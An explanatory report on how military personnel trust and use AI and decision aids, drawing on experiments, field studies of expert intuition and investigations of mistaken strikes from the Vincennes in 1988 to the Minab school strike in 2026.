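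*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an AI system that Israeli forces use in targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes the results of this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study.

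Preferring the human source is not necessarily an error. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025) distinguishes rejecting algorithms that outperform people from a "softer" form, preferring human judgement without clear evidence about which performs better. The Israeli result fits the softer form. An officer may reasonably want to know more about a machine's reasons before approving a strike that could kill civilians, and the effect of the extra detail is consistent with that. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were under scrutiny.

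### What officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description at once to estimate the effect of each. Officers read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the system's purpose, precision, human control, expected casualties and regulation.

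Officers trusted AI more when it was highly precise, when a person kept some control, when its purpose was not lethal and when international rules governed it. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, or from about 3.4 to 3.8 on the original scale. The sample was small. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses, and Lushenko describes them there as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

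Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems if these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets were wary, but they had to decide whether a particular recommendation was wrong, while Lushenko's cadets weighed a benefit against an error rate they already knew.

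Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. None of the officers had a system to use, so their ratings measure only the expectation. The West Point study measured both attitudes and behaviour. Cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on general trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but changed their answers much less often after receiving its advice. Someone can have a high opinion of a machine and still believe, perhaps correctly, that their own answer is better.

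Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced technologies that they do not trust. For example, a supervisor watching four drones might rate their trust in the software that labels launchers at two out of five, and still press "accept" because there is no time to look at the picture.

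## Field studies of experienced decision-makers: when heuristics work

In most experiments on bias, a researcher knows the right answer and counts how often people miss it. Field researchers instead study how experienced people make decisions in difficult jobs, such as fighting fires or defending a warship. Many of them use shortcuts that would look like errors in a laboratory, and they often get good results. A drone supervisor who presses "accept" after a four-second glance may also be using a shortcut that often works.

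### Decisions outside the laboratory

The study of naturalistic decision-making grew out of largely unsuccessful attempts to turn formal theories of choice into training and decision aids for the US Army. In 1985 the Army's research institute began to fund studies of how people decide under operational conditions (Klein, 1997, *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*). In 1989, more than 30 specialists met in Dayton, Ohio, to compare their work, and the meeting led to the book *Decision Making in Action*.

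In the opening chapter of Klein's collection, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argue that earlier research focused on the moment of choice, when a person with stable goals picks from a fixed set of options. They list eight features of real settings that this approach tends to leave out. For example, suppose Drone 3 takes off to watch a bridge for a friendly convoy. Twenty minutes later, an ambush stops the convoy short of the bridge, and headquarters asks the operator to help find the soldiers a way out.

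| Feature | In Drone 3's mission |
|---|---|
| Ill-structured problems | Nobody has said which routes to consider or what would make one safe |
| Uncertain, dynamic environments | The pictures are blurred and the attackers keep moving |
| Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals | The bridge no longer matters, and the fastest way out may not be the safest |
| Action/feedback loops | Flying lower gives a better picture, but the attackers may hear the drone and move |
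| Time stress | The convoy is under fire |
| High stakes | A mistake could kill soldiers or villagers |
| Multiple players | The operator, an analyst and the convoy's commander each know part of the situation |
| Organisational goals and norms | Standing orders restrict how low the drone may fly |

When a problem is ill-structured, people have to work out what it is before they can solve it. For example, an operator supporting a convoy under attack could look for an open road, the attackers, or a place where the convoy could safely wait. A researcher who scored only how quickly the operator found an open road would already have made the hardest decision for the operator, which is what to look for.

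When goals change, the value of evidence changes too. A lorry parked across a side road was irrelevant while the drone was on its way to the bridge, but after the ambush it may be the most important thing in view. Software still set to the old goal will recommend going back to the bridge. Accepting that recommendation would be a mistake, but an operator who rejects it may look averse to automation if the log records only how often operators reject the computer's plan.

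Goals often change. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes how planners can replace a list of top-priority targets hours before a mission, which leaves a rigid computer system working on targets nobody wants any more. Goals can also be unclear without changing. Klein's team studied the crew of a slow radar aircraft, who must decide when to flee an approaching enemy. They lose the radar picture if they leave too early, but may lose the aircraft if they wait too long. The right time to leave depends on how important the mission is at that moment, which no computer formula could determine.

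Standard procedures help less when the usual way of reaching a goal would no longer achieve it. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021), in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, describe a helicopter commander who was flying soldiers to capture someone at a house. Three minutes away, the commander saw a wall around the house that had not been in the photographs. The usual procedure was to land outside the wall, where there was plenty of room. But the soldiers had no ladders, and the plan depended on getting in and out before anyone could react.

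### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people can choose an action without comparing it with others. A fire in a four-storey block of flats shows how it works:

1. **Recognise the kind of situation.** The commander saw flames in a laundry chute in the basement but no smoke outside, and judged that the fire had only just started.
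2. **Draw on what usually goes with it.** Recognition suggested a goal (put the fire out), a cue to watch (how far up the chute the fire had got), an expectation (crews could get above it in time) and a typical action (send hoses to the first and second floors).
3. **Notice when an expectation fails.** The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and the commander saw smoke coming from under the roof. The whole building was now in danger, so the goal became to rescue the people inside.
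4. **Imagine carrying out the typical action.** If it seems likely to work, the person does it. If it has a flaw, they try to repair it, and if they cannot, they consider the next most typical action.
5. **Act on the first option that seems good enough.**

The crews got everyone out, although the fire destroyed the building.

In the simplest cases people recognise a situation and act at once, spending little or no time on steps 3 and 4. When they do imagine an action, they test it on its own merits. At a forest fire, for example, a team planned to move its crews along a main road until someone pointed out that a small change in the wind would bring the fire across that road. The team switched to a less convenient road without scoring the two against each other.

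The third step offers some protection against confirmation bias if the expectations are specific enough to be proved wrong. An operator who thinks a vehicle is a launcher may be surprised if they expect a support truck within the hour and none arrives, but will almost never be surprised if they expect only "activity nearby".

Mental simulation can also go wrong. Klein applies the model to an Israeli general who had to judge an unidentified aircraft in 1973. It had seemed about to land and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do this, could not think of a reason, and ordered fighters to force it down. The aircraft was a lost Libyan airliner, and more than 100 people died. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to specify a better strategy.

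One improvement, based on Bayes' rule, is to ask how often people miss an innocent explanation that exists. Suppose a general fails to find an innocent explanation for 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 40 per cent of innocent ones that behave oddly. The failure has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25. If one odd flight in fifty is hostile, failing to find an innocent explanation raises the probability of hostility from 2 per cent to about 4.

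### Fire commanders and chess players

The model came from interviews with experienced city fire commanders about difficult fires they had recently fought. Klein and colleagues expected the commanders to compare a couple of options before choosing. The commanders said they did not compare options at all, and some denied making decisions. They made more than 80 per cent of the decisions in under a minute, and the situation changed about five times in each fire.

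The researchers went through the interviews and classed each decision by whether the commander had considered options side by side. They counted any sign of a comparison, even one that the commander had abandoned. Klein reports the results alongside those of later studies:

| People studied | Decisions | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
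| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Forest fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The well-known figure of 80 per cent is the highest in the table, partly because the first study included trivial decisions while the second counted only non-routine ones. The tank platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, so their low figure fits the idea that recognition takes experience. The difference between expert and novice fire commanders also fits, but with so few decisions it could easily be due to chance.

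Reliance on recognition also varied with the kind of decision. Forest fire commanders used it for 56 per cent of their decisions about the fire itself, but for only 39 per cent of organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

These percentages measure how people decided, not how well. A chess experiment gives better evidence on decision quality. Klein and colleagues showed 16 skilled players four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned in each. Grandmasters had already judged which moves were acceptable. Klein reports that 41 of the 64 first moves (64 per cent) were acceptable, compared with 20 of the 124 legal moves (16 per cent).

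The players' first ideas were therefore far better than random ones, which supports the model's main claim. But more than a third were unacceptable, so a player who always acted on the first idea would have made many poor moves. Chess is also unusually good for learning patterns, because the rules never change and players often see the consequences of a bad move quickly.

### Naval officers and the TADMUS project

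Officers on warships face a problem closer to a drone supervisor's, since they also judge distant objects from symbols on a screen. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* reports interviews with 31 experienced people from US Navy ships that carry the Aegis air-defence system. The interviewees described 14 real incidents, and the researchers identified 183 decisions in them. Of these, 103 were about what was happening, such as whether an aircraft was a threat.

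The officers made all 103 judgments about the situation either by matching its features to what they knew or by building a story to explain the facts. They chose a course of action by recognition 95 per cent of the time. An aid that only recommends actions would therefore help little with judgments about the situation, which these officers had to make most often.

This research helped shape Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a Navy project to improve displays and training for such crews. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly wanted a format that minimised the mismatch between the display and the way officers think. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a prototype that built on officers' natural strategies but also tried to compensate for limits in how people process information.

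People who build a story to make sense of odd facts can also use it to explain away a fact that should change their minds. This may have happened to the Navy personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's studies. Perrin and colleagues tested the pattern-matching defence of heuristics on trained naval officers and found that the order of the evidence still affected the officers' judgments, so people can be skilled at recognising patterns and still be biased when they assess a threat.

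### Cohen's case against the laboratory

In two of his three chapters in Klein's collection, Marvin Cohen disputes a line of reasoning he finds in much laboratory research. The reasoning is that people's decisions break a formal rule, so their methods are faulty, and so they will get bad results. Cohen raises two challenges to each of these claims.

A bias need not lead to bad results, because it may rarely matter in practice. Cohen cites a review of medical diagnosis in which many biases had few chances to occur and almost no effect on treatment. People at work can also correct their errors over time. If the computer gives an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher, but the evidence in each new picture justifies only 20 per cent, an operator who moves halfway towards the right figure each time will be at 50 per cent after one picture, which looks like serious anchoring. After four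 pictures the operator will be at 24 per cent. An operator who has to decide after the first picture, however, will still be far from the right figure.

Heuristics may also be reasonable when judged by effort as well as accuracy, as when people in the Tomahawk simulator settled for a good enough missile. On this view, people err when they balance the two badly, for example by sticking to a crude rule when a few more seconds would make the decision much more accurate. People also interpret new facts through patterns they have learned, which lets them act on incomplete information but causes occasional mistakes when the pattern does not apply.

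Cohen's most ambitious argument challenges the formal rules themselves, or at least how researchers apply them. In a famous problem, people are told that 15 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and that a witness to a hit-and-run accident says the cab was blue. They tend to trust the witness and neglect the 15 per cent. But the proportion of cabs that are blue is not the same as the proportion of hit-and-run accidents that blue cabs cause. Similarly, an operator who knows that one long vehicle in twenty is a launcher may doubt that the figure applies to a covered vehicle beside a military road.

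Cohen admits that this defence is incomplete, because people do use the 15 per cent figure when there is no witness. He suggests that they assume a figure is relevant until it conflicts with something else, then question it. Similarly, people who expect change may appear to give too much weight to the latest trend. That weight may be justified if missing a real change would do much more harm than a false alarm.

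Experienced people can still be wrong. Cohen thinks that explaining away one contrary fact is often sensible, but that it is an error to keep doing so without noticing how much doubt has built up. Suppose an operator is 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is a launcher, then receives five independent reports, each twice as likely if the vehicle is harmless as if it is a launcher. Any one report could be a mistake or a trick, but an operator who dismisses them one at a time will still be 90 per cent sure, when the five together should lower that confidence to about 22 per cent.

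This definition of confirmation bias is more useful for people at work than one based on a single failure to follow Bayes' rule, but it is harder to apply. Cohen gives no general threshold for how much explaining away is too much, and he also warns of the opposite error, accepting a report that deserved suspicion.

### When simple rules do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends heuristics on different grounds. He argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones under uncertainty, when people have too little information to estimate everything a complex method needs. The complex method may then fit chance variation in the data as if it were a real pattern.

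For example, suppose an operator wants to know how long lorries usually stop at a certain farm. The usual stop differs between farms by about 3 minutes, but individual stops at any one farm vary by about 12. The operator can use the average for the whole district, which is well known, or the average of the stops recorded at that farm.

| Stops recorded at the farm | Typical error using the farm's own average | Typical error using the district average |
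|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 36 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

With only four stops on record, the operator does better by ignoring the information about the particular farm. A statistician could do better still by combining the two averages, but would need to know how much farms differ, and in a new district perhaps nobody knows that.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such rules fast and frugal heuristics. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) distinguishes these general tools, which even a novice can use, from the recognition he studies, which depends on a large store of patterns from experience. One heuristic, "take the best", uses only the most important cue that separates the options. In a study of burglary that Klein describes, experienced burglars and police officers both judged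 houses this way, while novices added up several cues. How well the rule works depends on the cue, and the two experienced groups used different ones. The burglars relied on whether a house had an alarm, and the police on whether it had easy access at ground level.

Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the Role of Psychological Heuristics in Operational Research*, designed a simple rule for soldiers at checkpoints, who may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a suicide bomber. It has three questions:

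1. Is there more than one person in the car? If so, treat them as civilians.
2. If the driver is alone, does the car slow down or stop when it should? If not, treat it as a threat.
3. If it does, is there any other sign of danger, such as a match with an intelligence warning? If so, treat it as a threat. Otherwise, treat the driver as a civilian.

Keller and Katsikopoulos applied the rule, which is simple enough for a soldier to memorise, to reports of past incidents in Afghanistan and estimated that it would have reduced civilian casualties by more than 60 per cent. But very few of the incidents were real attacks, so the reports are weak evidence of how many bombers the rule would miss. Attackers who learned the rule could also evade it by putting a second person in the car.

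Rules of this kind can work against confirmation bias. Flach, Feufel and colleagues (2017), in *Decisionmaking in practice*, describe two that emergency doctors use together. The "common thing" rule leads doctors to look for evidence that a patient has the most likely illness. The "worst thing" rule leads them to look for evidence that would rule out a rare but deadly one, for example by ordering a heart test for an older woman with nausea. A drone operator could do the same before a strike by checking that the vehicle looks like a launcher and then looking for signs of a family nearby.

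### Objections to the field studies

Much of the evidence for the recognition-primed model comes from people's memories of their own thinking. Klein acknowledges that people may distort their accounts, through poor memory or for other reasons. A commander who briefly considered another plan might forget it once the first one had worked. Commanders might also compare some options unconsciously. Klein replies that nobody can prove that something did not happen, and that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in hidden comparisons. That is fair, but the percentages still depend on what people could recall. Researchers have since reported similar results from simulated exercises and from videotapes of flight crews in a simulator, which depend less on memory.

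Telling a good decision from a bad one is a harder problem. Naturalistic researchers often study tasks with no right answer, and Klein says they therefore treat experts' strategies as the standard. This makes it difficult to discover when the experts are wrong. Results are not a reliable standard either, because a good decision can turn out badly. The commander at the laundry-chute fire saved everyone but lost the building, and nobody can say for certain whether starting the rescue earlier would have been better.

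The choice of people to interview may also make their methods look more effective than they are. Researchers usually look for respected experts, who have by definition done well or at least lasted. If good and bad commanders both make 80 per cent of their decisions by recognition, interviewing only the good ones will make recognition look like the reason for their success. Comparing experts with novices does not solve this, since a researcher would need to compare successful veterans with unsuccessful ones.

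Klein thinks recognition suits experienced people under time pressure in changing conditions, and that comparing options is better for problems that involve heavy calculation, such as scheduling. In *Decision Making in Action* he warns that recognition can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception" when people try to anticipate the worst that an enemy might do. Tolcott's intelligence analysts, who held on to their first prediction of the enemy's route, had a similar task.

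### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman had helped to found the research on heuristics and biases that Klein criticised. The two spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and published the result as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust when it meets two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** The situation must offer cues that are reliably related to what is true or what will happen.
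- **A chance to learn.** The person must have had long practice, with feedback good enough to teach them what the cues mean.

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player still loses hands, but the odds favor good play over time. Confidence is not one of the conditions, because people can feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn. Klein adds that many self-proclaimed experts convince others of their ability but do no better than chance.

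The two conditions help explain why research on experts gives such mixed results. Orasanu and Connolly, in Klein's collection, cite a study in which experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care recognised life-threatening infections one or two days before laboratory tests could confirm them. The nurses then learned from the tests whether they had been right. Other studies have found that experience gives little advantage to clinical psychologists or economic forecasters, who have to predict outcomes that depend on many unknown influences.

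The conditions apply to individual tasks, so the same person can have reliable intuitions about one part of a job and unreliable ones about another. The ratings below are judgments about a typical drone supervisor's work, and they would change with the equipment and the mission.

| Task | Are the cues regular? | Does the supervisor learn the truth? | Should intuition be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
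| Judging whether a drone will arrive on time | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Yes, though a computer may be better |
| Recognising a common vehicle in a clear picture | Yes | Yes, if training uses confirmed examples | Yes |
| Recognising an equipment fault | Yes, for common faults | Often, from engineers after landing | For common faults only |
| Identifying a vehicle in a blurred picture | Partly | Mainly when someone goes to look | As a reason to look again |
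| Judging whether the computer's advice is right | Until the software or the setting changes | Rarely, if the mistake has no visible result | Only with records of past accuracy |
| Judging what people on the ground intend | Weakly, and opponents may deceive | Seldom | Not by itself |
| Judging whether a building is free of civilians | Weakly | Late or never | Not by itself |

A supervisor's intuition about timing is a good candidate for trust because every flight provides feedback. An operator who has watched hundreds of drones fly into a headwind may sense that one will be late before working it out. The same operator may also have watched hundreds of groups of men from the air without ever learning who they were. That experience could make the operator's judgments about such groups faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

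Strikes often provide less feedback than they seem to. Klein notes that a modern bomb can explode inside a building and leave it standing, so even the people who chose the weapon may struggle to tell whether it worked. A picture of the damage is even weaker evidence of who was inside.

Regularity can also disappear without warning. A supervisor may have learned over two years that the software confuses drilling rigs with launchers. An update may replace that error with a different one, and the supervisor's once justified distrust will then lead to the wrong corrections. An opponent who notices which vehicles attract drones can also deliberately change the pattern.

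Feedback on only some decisions can be almost as misleading as no feedback. Suppose a district contains 100 long vehicles, 20 of them launchers. The operator sends a drone to inspect the 15 most suspicious and finds 10 launchers. Two out of three suspicions were correct, which seems to the operator a good record for such a difficult task. But the operator has also missed 10 launchers among the 85 vehicles that looked harmless, and will not discover this through routine work. Sending drones to a random sample of the dismissed vehicles would help, since inspecting 17 of them would reveal two launchers on average.

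## Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can interview the crew, compare the crew's beliefs with the recordings, and establish what was on the ground. This lets them study real decisions with deadly consequences, which no experiment can do. But investigators study these decisions because the outcome was bad, and they know that outcome before they start.

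### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. It flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. A sailor reported a transponder code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Others then reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker might. The captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, ordered the crew to fire.

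The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the system had worked as designed. The investigators thought the sailor's equipment might still have been pointing at the airfield, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. They attributed the false reports partly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit a story they expect.

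The mistake about altitude could have been decisive. Suppose that after the F-14 report an officer put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent. Suppose also that an airliner is nine times as likely as an attacker to climb, and an attacker is nine times as likely as an airliner to descend. Reading the climb correctly would lower the officer's estimate to 10 per cent, while mistaking it for a descent would raise it to 90 per cent.

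A captain also has to weigh the risk of not firing at an attacker against the risk of firing by mistake. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, and killed 37 sailors. If a captain expects an attack to kill 37 people and a mistaken shot to kill 290, and values all the lives equally, firing saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack is above about 89 per cent. With these numbers, misreading the altitude is enough to make a careful captain fire.

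Cummings and colleagues see anchoring in the crew's failure to revise its initial idea that the aircraft was an F-14, and availability in how easily the crew could imagine another attack after the one on the Stark. Both explanations are plausible, but the crew also had good reasons to expect trouble. Kahn and colleagues note in their brief on automation bias that intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Taking such a warning seriously is not a bias, but it was an error to let it change how people read a number on a screen.

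Kahn and colleagues present the incident as a bias against automation because the crew did not use correct information from Aegis, but they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise this information. If the crew never took in the altitude, they could not have rejected it. They would be more like the students in Manzey's experiments who opened the right readings but could not report what they showed. To show algorithm aversion, an investigator would need evidence that officers knew what the computer indicated and preferred their own view. The false F-14 code also came from the ship's equipment, so the crew trusted one machine reading while missing others.

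The display may also have contributed. It gave altitude as a number on a small screen, without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an officer had to remember the previous reading. The airliner's track number, which identified it on the display, also changed during the incident. Later analysts raised the possibility that the old number had passed to a US military aircraft that was descending far away. An officer who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

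### Patriot missiles, 2003

In 2003, US Army crews in the Iraq war trusted the Patriot missile system too much. Cummings and colleagues describe three incidents. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado. Two days later, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two Patriot shots killed three airmen.

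In the Tornado case, the operators saw a track that the computer had classified as an anti-radar missile coming towards them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, so they concluded that the battery was under attack. The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, that the computer's criteria for anti-radar missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The operators therefore had little specific evidence against the computer's classification and few ways to get more.

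The Patriot operators had a general reason for doubt. Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot radars placed close together were known to show false targets on the screen. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. With 40,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, for example, a computer that identified every missile correctly but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would still be wrong in four of its 14 alarms.

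Sources give different figures for how long operators had to act on such doubts. Cummings and colleagues say operators have about 15 seconds to veto a launch in automatic mode (management by exception), which they consider too short to rule out a false target or a friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The figures may not be comparable, since the first is a general limit and the second comes from a particular incident.

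Cummings and colleagues write that people believed the problem lay in the automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified aircraft. If so, requiring approval did not prevent the mistake. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode would have helped only if the person approving the shot had the time, information and training to refuse.

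Kahn and colleagues trace the operators' trust to the Army's policies. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. A 2003 Army document, which Cummings and colleagues quote, described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the weapon.

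This was clearly over-reliance, but it may not have been automation bias in the narrower sense. An operator with 15 seconds and a poor radio link may have had no contrary evidence to disregard and no time to look for any. The F-16 pilot's error is also hard to classify, because the warning correctly indicated that a radar was targeting the aircraft and was wrong only about whose radar it was.

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's preference for the machine with the Navy's preference for human judgment, and conclude that either approach can fail. The incidents support that conclusion, but they can't show which approach fails more often, because the Army and Navy systems faced different threats 15 years apart and nobody has compared how many engagements each handled correctly.

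### Uruzgan, 2010

In other cases, operators had hours to decide. On 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was working with Afghan soldiers near a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, when an aircraft's crew spotted vehicles moving before dawn. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack the team. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for more than three hours. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent comments by text chat.

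The crew saw groups of men and what they took for weapons. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew treated this as another sign that they were insurgents. They concluded that the vehicles were carrying an attacking force. But the analysts in Florida reported seeing children, and the vehicles turned away from the soldiers they were supposedly about to attack. US helicopters fired on the vehicles when they were about 12 kilometres from the soldiers. The passengers were civilians, and the strike killed as many as 23 of them.

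Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military investigation, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. For example, the crew described the children to the ground commander as adolescents. McHale also blamed poorly functioning command posts, which failed to analyse the incoming information and give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

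The evidence for confirmation bias is unusually good here because a recording preserved what the crew said before anyone knew the outcome. A crew member complained that the analysts were quick to identify children but not rifles. The picture was blurred, so it was reasonable to doubt either identification. But the crew seem, from the recording, to have been much more willing to doubt the identification of children, which would have stopped the strike.

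The ground commander could have reached the wrong conclusion without being biased. Suppose the video contains six independent pieces of evidence. Three are each twice as likely if the convoy is hostile, and the other three are each twice as likely if it is civilian. The six cancel out, so a commander who starts out 50 per cent sure that the convoy is hostile should remain 50 per cent sure after seeing them all. If the crew pass on only the three that suggest hostility, a commander who applies Bayes' rule correctly will be 89 per cent sure. Training the commander to weigh evidence better would not have corrected this error, because it came from the missing evidence.

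### Kabul, 2021

Confirmation bias appears by name in the official findings on a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that another attacker might use a white Toyota Corolla, and they followed one by drone for about eight hours. They saw it stop at a place they associated with the Islamic State group, and later saw men load containers into it. They concluded that the driver was preparing a bomb.

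The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the containers probably held water. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of his family's home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

White Corollas were common in Kabul, so the match with the intelligence was weak evidence. Suppose that one of 5,000 white Corollas belongs to a bomber, and that a bomber's car is 200 times as likely as any other to stop at the suspicious address. A Corolla that stops there has about a 4 per cent chance of being the bomber's. Over eight hours, the observers then see ten ordinary events, such as a detour or someone lifting a container, each only 1.1 times as likely if the driver is a bomber. The probability should rise to about 9 per cent. Observers who read a little too much into each event, treating it as twice as likely if the driver is a bomber, will reach 98 per cent.

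Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law. His review also identified contrary evidence in the video, which showed a child at the site about two minutes before the strike, although he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

The failure to notice the small figure that appeared briefly on the screen is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than the Uruzgan recording, because someone with no opinion about the driver might also have missed it. The interpretation of the containers is better evidence, because the analysts saw them and mistook an everyday object for part of a bomb. An investigator would still want to know how the same analysts interpreted containers in cars they had no reason to suspect.

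The US Central Command investigation file, which the military released in 2023, shows that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and assessed within about three hours that at least three children were dead. Senior officers nevertheless defended the strike in public for more than two weeks. An investigator who relied on the officers' statements could mistake the military's slowness to admit an error for confirmation bias among the analysts.

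Neither the Uruzgan strike nor the Kabul strike is a case of automation bias. Computers carried the video and messages, but no decision aid recommended a strike. In both cases, people formed the initial belief by interpreting intelligence, and people decided what the video showed.

### The school in Minab, 2026

Software's role is much less clear in a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm in conflicts, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News.

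The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Just Security describes missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school on the same day. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to outdated data. By mid-September the government had still not directly accepted responsibility.

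A Tomahawk is an unmanned system, but the mistake seems to have come well before launch. The strike's planners had a record that listed the school building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and they concluded that it was a military target, which it had once been. A fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to the New York Times, and satellite pictures showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth.

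These signs were less obvious to someone who did not already suspect a change. An Associated Press reconstruction, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), places the school inside the same walled compound as the Guard base. A reviewer who saw only a recent picture might have seen a walled site with several buildings, as the record suggested. The new fence and entrances would have stood out most to someone comparing the recent picture with an old one.

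Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how such a target normally reaches a missile crew, citing former military leaders:

1. Analysts choose the target from intelligence and satellite pictures, often years before a war.
2. Central Command keeps it on a list that military lawyers examine.
3. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people look at the target again.
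4. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite pictures and look for changes.

Reviewers who trust the record will see nothing odd, so they will not ask for a comparison that could prove it wrong. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab.

Later reporting suggests that the military's own systems already held the necessary information. The Decoder relays a report that an analyst had noted changes at the site, but that others missed the note because the systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources alleged that the military's targeting software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

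If those sources are right, people in the Minab case disregarded a correct computer warning, which is the reverse of automation bias. They may have become used to such warnings. If only four of 400 targets with a warning about old data have become civilian sites, an official who ignores a warning will avoid hitting a civilian site 99 times in 100. But if a strike on one of the four would kill 150 people, ignoring a warning would lead to 1.5 deaths on average.

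The role of artificial intelligence is the most disputed part of the case. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and supports targeting decisions. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons. That does not show that Maven selected the school. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and say that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years. According to Just Security, officials also considered an error by an AI targeting system unlikely.

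The Pentagon's investigators may have reached a different conclusion. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in the small partisan outlet Crust News, relays a Bloomberg report of 15 October. According to that account, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

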